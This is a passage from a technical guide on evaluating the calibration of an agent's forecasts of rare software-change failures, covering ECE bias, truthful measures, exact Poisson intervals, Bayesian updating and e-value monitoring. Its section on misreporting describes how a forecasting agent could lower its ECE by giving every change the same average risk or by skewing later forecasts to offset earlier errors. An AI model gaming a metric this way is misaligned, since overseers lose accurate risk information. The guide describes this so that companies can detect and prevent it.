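With ten equal-width bins, expected calibration error (ECE) puts every forecast below 10% in the same bin. Suppose half of a company's changes have a true failure risk of 0.3% and the other half 0.1%, but an agent forecasts 0.1% for the first half and 0.3% for the second. Its average forecast is 0.2% and 0.2% of the changes fail, so with enough data its ECE is zero. Yet every forecast is wrong by 0.2 percentage points, and the agent rates the riskier half as safer.

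Separating forecasts of 0.1% and 0.3% takes at least 334 equal-width bins, nearly all of them empty. Two equal-mass bins would separate them here, but equal-mass bins can mix high and low forecasts when only a few changes are risky. With ten such bins, the informed agent's 100 forecasts of 10% fall in the top bin with 900 forecasts of 0.1%.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error and can greatly understate it. For any set of bins and any model with continuously varying forecasts, they construct a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured an image classifier whose calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

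Binning therefore biases ECE in two ways. Cancellation makes it too low, and small samples make it too high. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, call these effects binning bias and statistical bias. Either can be larger, so ECE can be above or below the true error, even on average. Widening the bins increases binning bias but reduces statistical bias. If true risk varies smoothly with the forecast, their bound on the total bias is smallest when the number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of the sample size.

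This helps little in practice when failures are rare. The cube root of 10,000 is about 22, and 22 equal-mass bins would contain less than one failure each on average. For 10,000 forecasts in ten equal-width bins, the paper's limit on the statistical bias, which has to hold for any base rate, is 0.037, almost 19 times the base rate here.

### Subtracting the expected bias

One correction, which Kumar and colleagues take from meteorology, is to estimate how much of each gap is due to chance and subtract it. This works most neatly with squared gaps. If *n*ᵢ changes each have a risk *y*, chance alone gives their failure rate a variance of *y*(1 − *y*)/*n*ᵢ, which is also the average squared gap of a calibrated agent. The debiased estimator replaces the squared gap in each bin with

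(*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² − *y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ᵢ)/(*n*ᵢ − 1),

where *y*ᵢ is again the observed failure rate. The table applies this to a bin of 1,000 changes for which an agent correctly forecasts 0.2%.

| Failures in the bin | Chance | Squared gap (millionths) | Correction (millionths) | Debiased result (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0 | 2 | −2 |
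| 3 | 18.1% | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The results average zero, as they should for a calibrated agent, if the few bins with six or more failures are included, but individual results are much less useful. A bin with exactly the predicted two failures gives a negative squared error. A bin with no failures gets no correction, because the formula assigns no uncertainty to an observed rate of zero.

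Averaging ten such bins leaves a standard deviation of about 0.9 millionths. An agent that halved every forecast to 0.1% would have a true squared error of 1 millionth, so the noise is nearly as large as the error being measured. The correction does make better use of the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of forecasts needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself.

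Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps. The correction simulates new failure rates for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed rate, then subtracts the average amount by which the simulated gaps exceed the observed ones. With two failures in 1,000 changes and a forecast of 0.2%, the observed gap is zero and the corrected gap is −0.0011. The normal distribution fits poorly with so few failures, since about 8% of the simulated failure rates are below zero. Kumar and colleagues present the correction as a heuristic and assume that bins are not too small.

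### Choosing the number of bins automatically

The monotonic sweep, the estimator Roelofs and colleagues propose, assumes that higher forecasts go with higher true risks. It starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number of bins until the failure rate falls from one bin to the next. It then goes back to the previous number of bins and uses that to calculate ECE.

In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep had less bias than the debiased estimator, especially in small samples. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator did better. The best number of bins for these models was four or fewer, and the sweep did not select it well.

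Bins that average two failures each would almost never pass the sweep's test. If an agent forecasts close to 0.2% for 10,000 changes that all have that risk, ten bins have less than a one in 5,000 chance of having failure rates in ascending order. Even with only two bins, the rates are in the wrong order about 45% of the time. The method then falls back to a single bin and only compares the average forecast with the overall failure rate.

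The sweep reduces the upward bias, but it can also hide the worst kind of agent. For the backwards agent, the half of the changes with the lowest forecasts contains about 15 failures, and the other half about 5. The sweep treats this reversal as noise, uses a single bin and reports an ECE near zero. Roelofs and colleagues justify their assumption with an argument about models trained by maximum likelihood, which fits a model's probabilities to observed outcomes. Probabilities that an agent writes out in words are not guaranteed to satisfy that assumption.

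### Using recalibration to estimate the error

V-ECE, the estimator in Berta and colleagues' paper, uses a second model instead of bins. This model, a recalibrator, is trained to predict the true risk from the agent's forecast. To keep the recalibrator from fitting noise in the outcomes used to test it, the method splits the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until it has tested on every part.

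For each test change, V-ECE subtracts the forecast from the outcome (1 or 0). It keeps the sign of this difference if the recalibrated forecast is higher than the original and reverses it if the recalibrated forecast is lower. The average of the resulting values is the estimated calibration error. The recalibrator therefore only has to find the direction of each error, not its size. A wrong direction lowers the estimate on average, so the method tends to understate the true error.

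If an agent forecasts a 0.1% chance of failure for each of 10,000 changes and the true risk is 0.2%, each training set of 8,000 changes will have about 16 failures, while the forecasts imply 8. A simple recalibrator that compares these totals will, about 98% of the time, correctly find that the forecasts are too low, and the average estimate of the calibration error will be about 97% of the true value, 0.001. With ten bins, the recalibrator would have about 1.6 failures per bin. One bin in five would have none, which would wrongly suggest that the forecasts were too high, and the average estimate would be only 60% of the true error.

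Real estimates still vary a lot. Suppose a calibrated agent's 10,000 changes happen to produce 25 failures instead of the expected 20. The recalibrator will usually adjust the forecasts upward, and V-ECE will report an error of about 0.0005, a quarter of the base rate. When chance makes the average negative, the method reports zero.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on their 176 classifiers by generating outcomes from known risks. Its median estimate was 84% of the true error, compared with only 48% for a version with 15 equal-mass bins in the recalibrator. Most methods that fit and test on the same data overestimated the error in more than two-thirds of tests. But ordinary ECE with equal-mass bins was about as accurate as V-ECE overall, and several of the older methods were better at ranking models within a dataset. Berta and colleagues explain that an upward bias does not harm a ranking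 if all the models share it. The always-zero agent does not share it, so the bias can distort rankings of agents on rare failures.

They also prove that no estimator of the absolute error can be right on average whatever the true risk is. With a fixed number of outcomes, the average value of any estimate is a polynomial in the true risk, and polynomials are smooth. The absolute error has a sharp corner where the true risk equals the forecast, so no polynomial can match it.

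### How an agent can gain by misreporting

A calibration measure is called truthful if honest forecasts get the best expected score, as they do under a proper scoring rule. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE is not truthful. In the paper's example, the true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster therefore never repeats a prediction, so each prediction forms its own bin and the forecaster's ECE is at least one third however large the sample. A forecaster that always answers 50% has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

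The informed agent has the same incentive. With one bin for its 10% forecasts and another for its 0.1% forecasts, its expected ECE over 10,000 changes is about 0.00049 from chance alone. If it reported its average forecast of 0.2% every time, its expected ECE would fall to about 0.00035, because extra failures in one group could offset a shortfall in the other. The agent would get a better score even though the company could no longer tell from its forecasts which changes were risky.

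Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the forecaster's own average never raises its ECE, whatever the outcomes. The same is true of the distance to calibration and several other measures. A company that trained or selected agents on ECE would therefore favour those that predict the same risk for every change.

One proposed truthful alternative is the averaged two-bin calibration error. For each boundary between 0 and 1, it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes on each side, squares the two totals and adds them. The score is the average of these results over all boundaries, divided by the square of the number of forecasts. It is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up, so an honest forecaster's expected score is the same however the boundary divides its forecasts. The forecaster therefore can't gain by moving forecasts between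 bins.

This measure is truthful but still insensitive to rare failures. When the agent's only forecasts are 0.1% and 0.2%, a random boundary falls between them one time in a thousand. The backwards agent's expected score is only about 1% higher than the honest agent's.

Hartline and colleagues' second truthful measure, which uses equal-mass bins and squared gaps, works much better here. The table shows each agent's expected score for ten bins and 10,000 changes, with ties broken at random.

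| Agent | Expected squared error (millionths) |
|---|---|
| Informed | 1.9 |
| Constant | 2.0 |
| Always zero | 5.9 |
| Backwards | 10.9 |
| Hundredfold too low | 14.4 |

The informed agent now has the best expected score, and the three badly miscalibrated agents score far worse. The constant agent scores almost as well as the informed agent, which is acceptable because the score measures only calibration. The informed agent's score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 millionths due to chance, so one batch would not reliably reveal smaller calibration errors. A company that also wants to reward informative forecasts can use a proper score such as the Brier score.

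These results concern forecasts of one outcome, such as whether a change fails. An agent may instead pick one of several outcomes, such as a broken build or an outage, and rate its confidence in that pick. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a truthful measure is no longer truthful when applied to that confidence, and gives a corrected version.

An agent that sees outcomes between forecasts can also improve its ECE by misstating later risks to offset earlier errors. Suppose it honestly gives 1,000 changes a 0.2% risk and four of them fail, two more than expected. The next 1,000 changes only edit comments and can't fail. If the agent honestly gives them a 0% risk, its ECE is 0.001. If it says 0.2% again, it has forecast four failures in 2,000 changes and seen four, so its ECE is zero. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves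 that in this setting no measure can be perfectly truthful and still reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, although approximately truthful measures exist. A company can remove this opportunity by collecting a batch of forecasts before the agent learns any of the outcomes.

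## Measuring calibration with few failures

With 20 failures, a company can tell whether an agent's forecasts are too high or too low on average. It can learn a little about whether the error differs between low and high forecasts, and almost nothing about finer detail. It therefore makes sense to check the average first and look for finer errors only if there are enough failures.

Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.05% risk of failure for each of 8,000 changes and a 0.3% risk for each of another 2,000. The forecasts imply 4 expected failures in the first group and 6 in the second, for a total of 10. But 20 changes fail, 12 in the first group and 8 in the second.

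### An exact interval for the ratio

The observed/expected ratio is 20/10 = 2.0. To calculate a 95% interval for this ratio, the company treats the number of failures as a Poisson count and finds the range of averages that could plausibly have produced 20. A true average of 12.2 would give a 2.5% chance of 20 or more failures, and a true average of 30.9 would give a 2.5% chance of 20 or fewer. Dividing these limits by the 10 expected failures gives an interval of 1.2 to 3.1. The agent's forecasts averaged 0.1%, so the true failure rate was probably between 0.12% and 0.31%.

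For *O* observed failures, the limits are

lower = ½ χ²(0.025; 2*O*) and upper = ½ χ²(0.975; 2*O* + 2),

where χ²(*q*; *d*) is the *q* quantile of a chi-square distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. If *O* is 0, the lower limit is 0. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compared this method with several rivals and recommended it. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that the interval contains the true average more than 95% of the time, so it errs on the side of caution. The table compares it with the logarithmic approximation used earlier for planning.

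| Failures observed | Exact 95% limits | Approximate 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | none |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.14 to 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 1.0 to 9.3 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.4 to 18.6 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 12.9 to 31.0 |

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from national death rates. *Association between radiotherapy laterality and cardiovascular disease mortality in male breast cancer* computes exact intervals with R's `poisson.test` function because they are more accurate than approximations when there are few deaths.

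The exact interval assumes that the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, so it is too narrow if failures cluster. A rough correction divides both the observed and the expected failures by the design effect before computing the interval. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier example of batched changes, the interval would widen to about 0.8 to 4.1, and the company could no longer rule out that the forecasts were right on average.

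### Two or three forecast bands

The overall ratio would not reveal the backwards agent, so the company can also calculate the ratio separately for two or three bands of forecasts. A band needs about five expected failures to be of much use, and even then a test would detect a doubled risk only about half the time. With 10 expected failures in total, the company can use two bands.

The boundary between the two bands should split the expected failures, rather than the changes, roughly equally. Here it could be 0.1%, which puts 80% of the changes in the lower band. The table gives 97.5% intervals so that both will contain their true values at least 95% of the time.

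| Band | Changes | Expected failures | Observed failures | Ratio | 97.5% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 8,000 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 5.6 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,000 | 6 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.5 to 2.8 |

The low forecasts were clearly too low. But the company can't conclude that the high forecasts were right, because the record would also fit a true ratio of 2 in both bands.

The company has to choose the bin boundaries before it sees any outcomes. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this choice can matter. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is common in medicine, groups forecasts into bins and combines the differences between observed and expected counts into a single p-value. Henzi and colleagues applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. For one set of predictions, reasonable choices of bins gave p-values from 0 to 0.91,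 so a researcher could have made the predictions pass or fail by choosing the bins. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) advise against the test, partly because its p-value doesn't indicate the kind or size of the error.

### The recalibration line

Another way to look for errors that depend on the forecast is to fit a line on the log-odds scale:

logit(true risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(forecast),

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Lee and colleagues trace this approach to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. For a calibrated agent, the intercept *a* is 0, and *b*, the calibration slope described earlier, is 1.

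If the slope is 1, the true odds are *e*^*a* times the forecast odds for every forecast. For small risks, the odds are almost equal to the probability, so an intercept of 0.69 means that every risk is about twice as high as the agent stated. With a slope of 0.5, the forecasts are too spread out, so a tenfold difference between two of them corresponds to only about a threefold difference in true risk. A negative slope, such as the backwards agent's −6.8, means that higher forecasts go with lower risks.

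The slope alone is not enough to assess calibration, since the agent whose forecasts were a hundred times too low has an almost perfect slope of 1.02. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that of 40 recent papers that used the slope, 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

The intercept can also mislead. In the two-group example, twice as many changes failed as the agent predicted, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.55 and an intercept of −2.3, and a negative intercept seems to suggest that the forecasts were too high. This intercept describes the error at a forecast of 50%, where the logit is zero, and the agent never made a forecast near that. The company should instead fix the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept again, which is how Pavlou and colleagues define "calibration in the large". The result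 is about 0.7, which agrees with the ratio of 2 between actual and predicted failures.

The slope of 0.55 has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 1.05, so the forecasts may be far too spread out or not at all. When failures are rare, the variance formula that Pavlou and colleagues give implies that

standard error of the slope ≈ 1 / (√*O* × *s*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the forecasts' logits among the changes that fail. In this example *s* is 0.88 and the standard error is 0.25. The informed agent, whose forecasts of 10% and 0.1% are much further apart, would have a standard error of only 0.10 with the same number of failures.

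With very few failures, ordinary fitting can fail to give a finite slope, a problem statisticians call separation. After the first 2,000 changes, for example, only two have failed, both among the 400 with the higher forecast. Ordinary fitting chooses the line that makes the observed outcomes most likely. Since none of the 1,600 changes with the lower forecast failed, a steeper line always fits better, so the best slope is infinite.

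A common remedy, named after the statistician David Firth, adds a penalty that keeps the slope finite. When there are only two forecast values, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to each group. The estimated slope after 2,000 changes is then 1.7, with a rough interval from 0 to 3.4. The width of the interval shows that the estimate is still almost useless.

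The penalty also raises the estimated risk. It adds the equivalent of (*k* + 1)/2 failures to the data, where *k* is the number of predictors (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021, *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*). The recalibration line has one predictor, so the penalty adds the equivalent of one failure. This raises the average fitted risk by about 50% when there are two real failures and by about 5% when there are 20. Puhr and colleagues propose keeping the penalised slope and re-estimating the intercept so that the average fitted risk equals the observed failure rate. With all 20 failures, the penalised slope is 0.56, almost the same as the unpenalised slope.

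Penalties can't make up for a lack of failures. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* enlarged a small test set by copying each patient's record until there were enough events. A company should not copy its failures this way, because the copies add no information and make the results look more certain than they are.

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) say that reporting only the intercept and slope is defensible for small datasets, but warn that both can be close to ideal while the full calibration curve is far from the diagonal.

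### Comparing the record with simulated outcomes

Simulation works for any statistic, whereas the formulas so far are approximations or apply to only one. As when planning the sample size, the company generates outcomes as if every forecast were correct, but it now uses the agent's actual forecasts. It calculates the statistic from these outcomes, repeats this 10,000 times, and checks how often the simulated result is at least as extreme as the real one.

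For the agent in the example, only about 35 of 10,000 simulations would contain 20 or more failures. This is strong evidence that its forecasts were too low.

Simulation can also test whether the error depends on the forecast. The company keeps the total at 20 failures and distributes them at random, giving each change a chance in proportion to its forecast. The low band accounts for 4 of the 10 expected failures, so it should receive about 8 of the 20. It receives 12 or more, as in the real record, in 5.7% of simulations. The real record would therefore be a little unusual, but not surprising, if the agent had simply halved every risk.

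Calibration curves need this kind of comparison even more, because people easily see patterns in noise. When Riley and colleagues simulated samples of only 100 patients for the Covid-19 model, the curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30% among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, even though the predictions were correct.

If the company tries several statistics, it has to account for the higher chance of a false alarm. T-Cal, a test proposed by Lee and colleagues, compares forecasts with outcomes at several bin widths and checks each result against what a calibrated model would produce. It rejects calibration if the error at any width is large enough.

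The basic simulation assumes that changes fail independently. If one incident can affect many changes, the simulation has to include such incidents, or the clusters of failures they cause will look like miscalibration.

### Combining the record with prior knowledge

A company usually knows something about an agent before it has seen any failures, for example how earlier versions performed. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the ratio, and update it with the record. A gamma distribution is convenient because the update needs only addition. If the prior is Gamma(*α*, *β*), with a mean of *α*/*β*, and the agent's forecasts imply *E* failures when *O* occur, the updated distribution is

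Gamma(*α* + *O*, *β* + *E*).

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record with *α* observed and *β* expected failures. Gamma(4, 4) has a mean of 1 and gives a 95% probability that the ratio is between 0.3 and 2.2. After 20 failures against 10 expected, the distribution becomes Gamma(24, 14), with a mean of 24/14, or about 1.7. It gives a 99% probability that the forecasts were too low, but only a 20% probability that the true risk was more than twice the stated risk.

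These answers depend on the prior:

| Prior | What it assumes about the ratio | Updated mean | Updated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 1) | Around 1, with little confidence | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Gamma(4, 4) | Around 1, probably 0.3 to 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Gamma(16, 16) | Around 1, probably 0.6 to 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.97 to 1.9 |
| Gamma(6, 2) | Around 3, probably 1.1 to 5.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.1 |

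Someone who was confident that the agent was calibrated would still think it might be after 20 failures. Someone who had seen earlier versions fail three times as often as they forecast would expect this one to fail about twice as often as it forecast. With ten times as much data, 200 failures against 100 expected, the mean ratio of actual to forecast failures would be between 1.9 and 2.0 under the first three priors and 2.0 under the fourth.

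Porter argues that the choice of prior is personal, and that researchers should describe their measurements in a way that lets readers draw their own conclusions. Here, the company only needs to report the number of observed failures and the number expected, which readers can then add to a different prior.

A prior is most useful when there are hardly any failures. If an agent's forecasts imply three failures and none occur, the ratio of observed to predicted failures is 0, which is a poor estimate of future risk. A Gamma(4, 4) prior gives a more sensible posterior mean of 4/7, or about 0.6.

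### Checking the forecasts as outcomes arrive

A company that monitors an agent will want to check its record every week, but repeating an ordinary statistical test each time increases the chance of a false alarm. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that such a test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing is wrong. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate had rates of up to 15% when researchers could choose when to stop.

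An e-value avoids this problem. The company chooses a rival forecast *q* for each of the agent's forecasts *p* and starts with a score of 1. If the change fails, it multiplies the score by *q*/*p*. If the change does not fail, it multiplies the score by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). If the agent's forecast is right, the average factor is

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. It resembles a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. This rule, Ville's inequality, lets the company check the score after every change and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

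Suppose the agent states 0.1% every time and the company tests this against a rival forecast of 0.2%. Each failure doubles the score, and each success reduces it by about 0.1%. After 20 failures in 10,000 changes, the score is

2²⁰ × (0.998/0.999)⁹⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 48,

well past 20. Doubling each forecast of the agent with two groups gives about the same result. If the true risk is 0.2%, the score typically takes roughly 8,000 changes to reach 20, or 80 days at 100 changes a day.

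Being able to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. Dividing 1 by the e-value gives a valid p-value, which here is about 0.02. The simulation, which assumes a fixed number of changes, gave 0.0035. Henzi and colleagues likewise found that their e-value test detected fewer errors than the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test. However, in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) found that their e-values for another form of calibration were competitive with existing tests.

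The result also depends on the rival forecast. For the same 20 failures, the scores would be:

| Rival forecast | Score after 10,000 changes |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 22 |
| 0.2% | 48 |
| 0.3% | 7 |
| 0.4% | 0.1 |

The company must choose the rival before it sees the outcome, rather than pick the best row afterwards. Instead of choosing one rival, it can average the scores for several, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. The average of these four scores is 19.4, just short of 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that a weighted average over a whole prior distribution is also valid. With the Gamma(4, 4) prior, the score would be only about 8, because that prior puts much of its weight on ratios near or below 1. To detect forecasts that are too high, the company has to include a rival forecast lower than the agent's.

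Overlapping outcome windows cause a further difficulty. With a 14-day window, the agent forecasts today's changes before anyone knows the outcomes of those merged over the past two weeks. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) explains that simply multiplying the factors together then no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. One repair is to keep 14 separate scores, each using every fourteenth day, and average the highest value that each has reached. This repair also raises the alarm threshold by a factor of *e* × ln 14, or about 7, to 143. The other repair adjusts the individual factors and can be very conservative.

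With only 20 failures, the first repair would leave almost no evidence. If the failures were spread evenly over the 14 scores, the average final score would be about 1.4. Simple multiplication is still valid if the changes' outcomes are independent, so the company would do better to check whether failures share causes before giving up so much statistical power.

A score can also react slowly when a good agent gets worse. After 10,000 changes with the 10 failures that the agent predicted, the score would be about 0.05 and would have to grow 400-fold to reach 20. One solution is to start a new score each month and add up the scores. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, does this for models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. However, restarting changes the guarantee. For one of Xu's rules, which compares slope intervals started in different months, a false alarm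 will eventually occur, but it takes at least 20 months on average.

Xu also monitors the level and the slope separately. When interest rates fall, more borrowers repay early, even if the model still ranks them as well as before. Xu's slope test therefore takes each month's total of early repayments as given and considers only which loans were repaid. In data from January 2016 to August 2025, the level score passed 20 in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged. The slope test that ran from the start never raised an alarm for either model, but the rule based on restarts detected a fall in the unchanged model's slope in April 2018.

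A surge in traffic could similarly make all software changes more likely to fail without affecting which are riskiest. But Xu's slope analysis uses only months with at least five early repayments. A company that merges 3,000 changes a month at a 0.2% failure rate would have fewer than five failures in about 29% of months, so it would need to use periods longer than a month.

### Plots for small probabilities

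On an ordinary reliability plot, with axes from 0 to 100%, every forecast below 1% falls in the first hundredth of the width. Log-odds axes spread these forecasts out, so 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are almost equally spaced. If the true risk is always twice the forecast, the points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal.

The example agent would have two points on this plot. The first, at a forecast of 0.05%, has an observed rate of 0.15% and a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.26%. The second, at a forecast of 0.3%, has an observed rate of 0.40% and a 95% interval from 0.17% to 0.79%. A band with no failures can't be plotted as a point, because the log-odds of a zero rate are negative infinity, but the plot can show the band's upper limit with an arrow pointing down.

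If the forecasts take many values, isotonic regression can draw a reliability curve without bins chosen in advance. It assumes that true risk never falls as the forecast rises. It starts with the lowest forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed rate would otherwise go down. Dimitriadis and colleagues used this method in their solar-flare comparison.

The curve also needs an uncertainty band. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) construct one that has at least a 95% chance of containing the entire true curve, for any sample size. They recommend at least 5,000 observations for a usefully narrow band. The band is narrower near 0% than near 50%, which helps with rare failures. It widens as the agent uses more distinct forecast values, so rounding the forecasts makes it narrower. After *n* changes without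 a failure, the band's upper limit is about 6/*n* if the agent uses four forecast values and about 17/*n* if it uses a thousand.

For the backwards agent, isotonic regression would merge both groups into a flat line at 0.2%, close to the agent's forecasts. The company could still detect the problem from the unadjusted limits. If risk rises with the forecast, the 10 failures among the 100 changes with the lower forecast put the risk for all higher forecasts above about 4%. But the other 9,900 changes put that risk below about 0.2%, so the company can reject the assumption that risk rises with the forecast.

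To make a cumulative-difference plot, the company sorts the changes from the lowest forecast to the highest and plots the running total of failures minus the running total of forecasts. This requires neither bins nor a rising curve. For a calibrated agent, the line fluctuates around zero. The line rises where forecasts are too low and falls where they are too high. For the example agent, it rises to 8 over the first 8,000 changes and ends at 10. For the backwards agent, it rises to 9.9 over the first 100 changes and then falls back to zero, so the plot reveals errors that cancel out in the ratio.

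Lee and colleagues mention calibration measures built on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper statistics. On this plot, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic corresponds to the line's greatest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic corresponds to the distance between its highest and lowest points. With few failures, the company can judge either statistic by comparing it with values from outcomes simulated using the agent's forecasts.

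### Reporting the result

The company should decide, before seeing the outcomes, how large an error it can tolerate. For example, it might accept a ratio between 0.5 and 2. The agent is calibrated well enough if the whole interval lies inside that range, and not well enough if it all lies outside. Any other result is inconclusive. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues recommend a similar approach for full curves, because a test of perfect calibration can never show that a model is good enough, and with enough data it will reject almost every model.

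A report on the example agent could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure and time limit | Outage within 14 days of merging |
| Record | 10,000 changes by one version of the agent; no missing outcomes |
| Failures | 20 observed, 10 expected |
| Ratio | 2.0 (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1) |
| Forecasts below 0.1% | 12 observed, 4 expected; ratio 3.0 (97.5% interval 1.4 to 5.6) |
| Forecasts of 0.1% or more | 8 observed, 6 expected; ratio 1.3 (97.5% interval 0.5 to 2.8) |
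| Penalised slope | 0.56 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.05) |
| Simulation | 20 or more failures in 0.35% of simulated records |
| Bayesian estimate | 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5), using a Gamma(4, 4) prior |
| Running e-value | 48, against forecasts twice as high, chosen in advance |
| Shared causes | No incident involved more than one change |
| Conclusion | Forecasts were too low on average; the error may or may not exceed a factor of two |

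Smaller records will often be inconclusive. Suppose the agent forecasts 0.1% for each of 2,000 changes and three fail. It would be misleading to report "no significant miscalibration", because a test on 2,000 changes would miss a doubled risk about four times in five. The company could write instead:

> The agent's forecasts implied 2 failures, and 3 occurred, a ratio of 1.5 (95% interval 0.3 to 4.4). The true risk could be anywhere from a third of what the agent stated to more than four times as high, so we do not yet know whether its forecasts are accurate to within a factor of two. Even if they are exactly right, we will need about 12 failures to show that they are within a factor of two, which means about 10,000 more changes, or 100 days at the current rate. Until then, we will not use these forecasts to skip any checks.

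## Brier and log scores at low failure rates

To compare agents, a company needs a score that rewards discrimination as well as calibration. The Brier score and the log score both do this. For *n* forecasts *p*ᵢ with outcomes *y*ᵢ (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise),

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

log score = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)].

Both scores are penalties, so lower is better. If an agent forecasts a 0.2% chance of failure and the change fails, the Brier penalty is 0.998², or about 0.996, and the log penalty is ln 500, or about 6.2. If the change does not fail, the Brier penalty is 0.000004 and the log penalty is about 0.002.

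Both scores are strictly proper. Suppose the true risk is *q* and the agent states *p*. The expected Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The agent can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *p* = *q*. The expected log penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is (*p* − *q*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the penalty is lowest at *p* = *q*.

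### Why raw Brier scores are uninformative

If 0.2% of changes fail, an agent that always answers 0.2% has a Brier score of 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.001996. An agent that always answers 0% scores 0.002, a difference of 0.000004. Over 10,000 changes, chance variation in the number of failures gives either score a standard deviation of about 0.00045, more than a hundred times the difference. If a company scored one agent in January and the other in February, which agent scored better would mostly depend on which month had fewer failures.

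Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing Brier scores from different datasets. In his simulations, perfect forecasts for one set of medical risks had a median score of 0.168. Forecasts for another set received a better score, 0.064, even though they overstated the true risks by ten percentage points.

Splitting the score into three parts shows where it comes from. If the company groups changes that received the same forecast, then

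Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + Σ (*n*ᵢ/*n*)(*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² − Σ (*n*ᵢ/*n*)(*y*ᵢ − *b*)²,

where *b* is the observed base rate and group *i* has *n*ᵢ changes, a forecast of *f*ᵢ and a failure rate of *y*ᵢ. The first term is the base-rate uncertainty, which is the same for every agent. The second is the calibration error. The third is the resolution, which measures how much the failure rate differs between groups, and it lowers the penalty. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, proves the formula by expanding the squares.

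The table applies it to the five agents from the invented example. The base-rate uncertainty is 1,986 millionths for all of them.

| Agent | Calibration error (millionths) | Resolution (millionths) | Brier score (millionths) | Brier skill | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 4 | 0 | 1,990 | −0.2% | minus infinity |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1,986 | 0% | 0% |
| Informed | 0 | 97 | 1,889 | 4.9% | 23% |
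| Hundredfold too low | 99 | 97 | 1,988 | −0.1% | −28% |
| Backwards | 99 | 97 | 1,988 | −0.1% | −5% |

The backwards agent has as much resolution as the informed one, because resolution measures only how well an agent separates risky changes from safe ones, even if it gets them the wrong way round. Its error appears in the calibration term instead. In a small sample, chance inflates both terms. Ten groups of 1,000 changes each, all with a true risk of 0.2%, would show about 2 millionths of resolution and about 2 millionths of calibration error.

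The last two columns are skill scores, which compare an agent with a reference that gives every change the base rate:

skill = 1 − (agent's score / reference's score).

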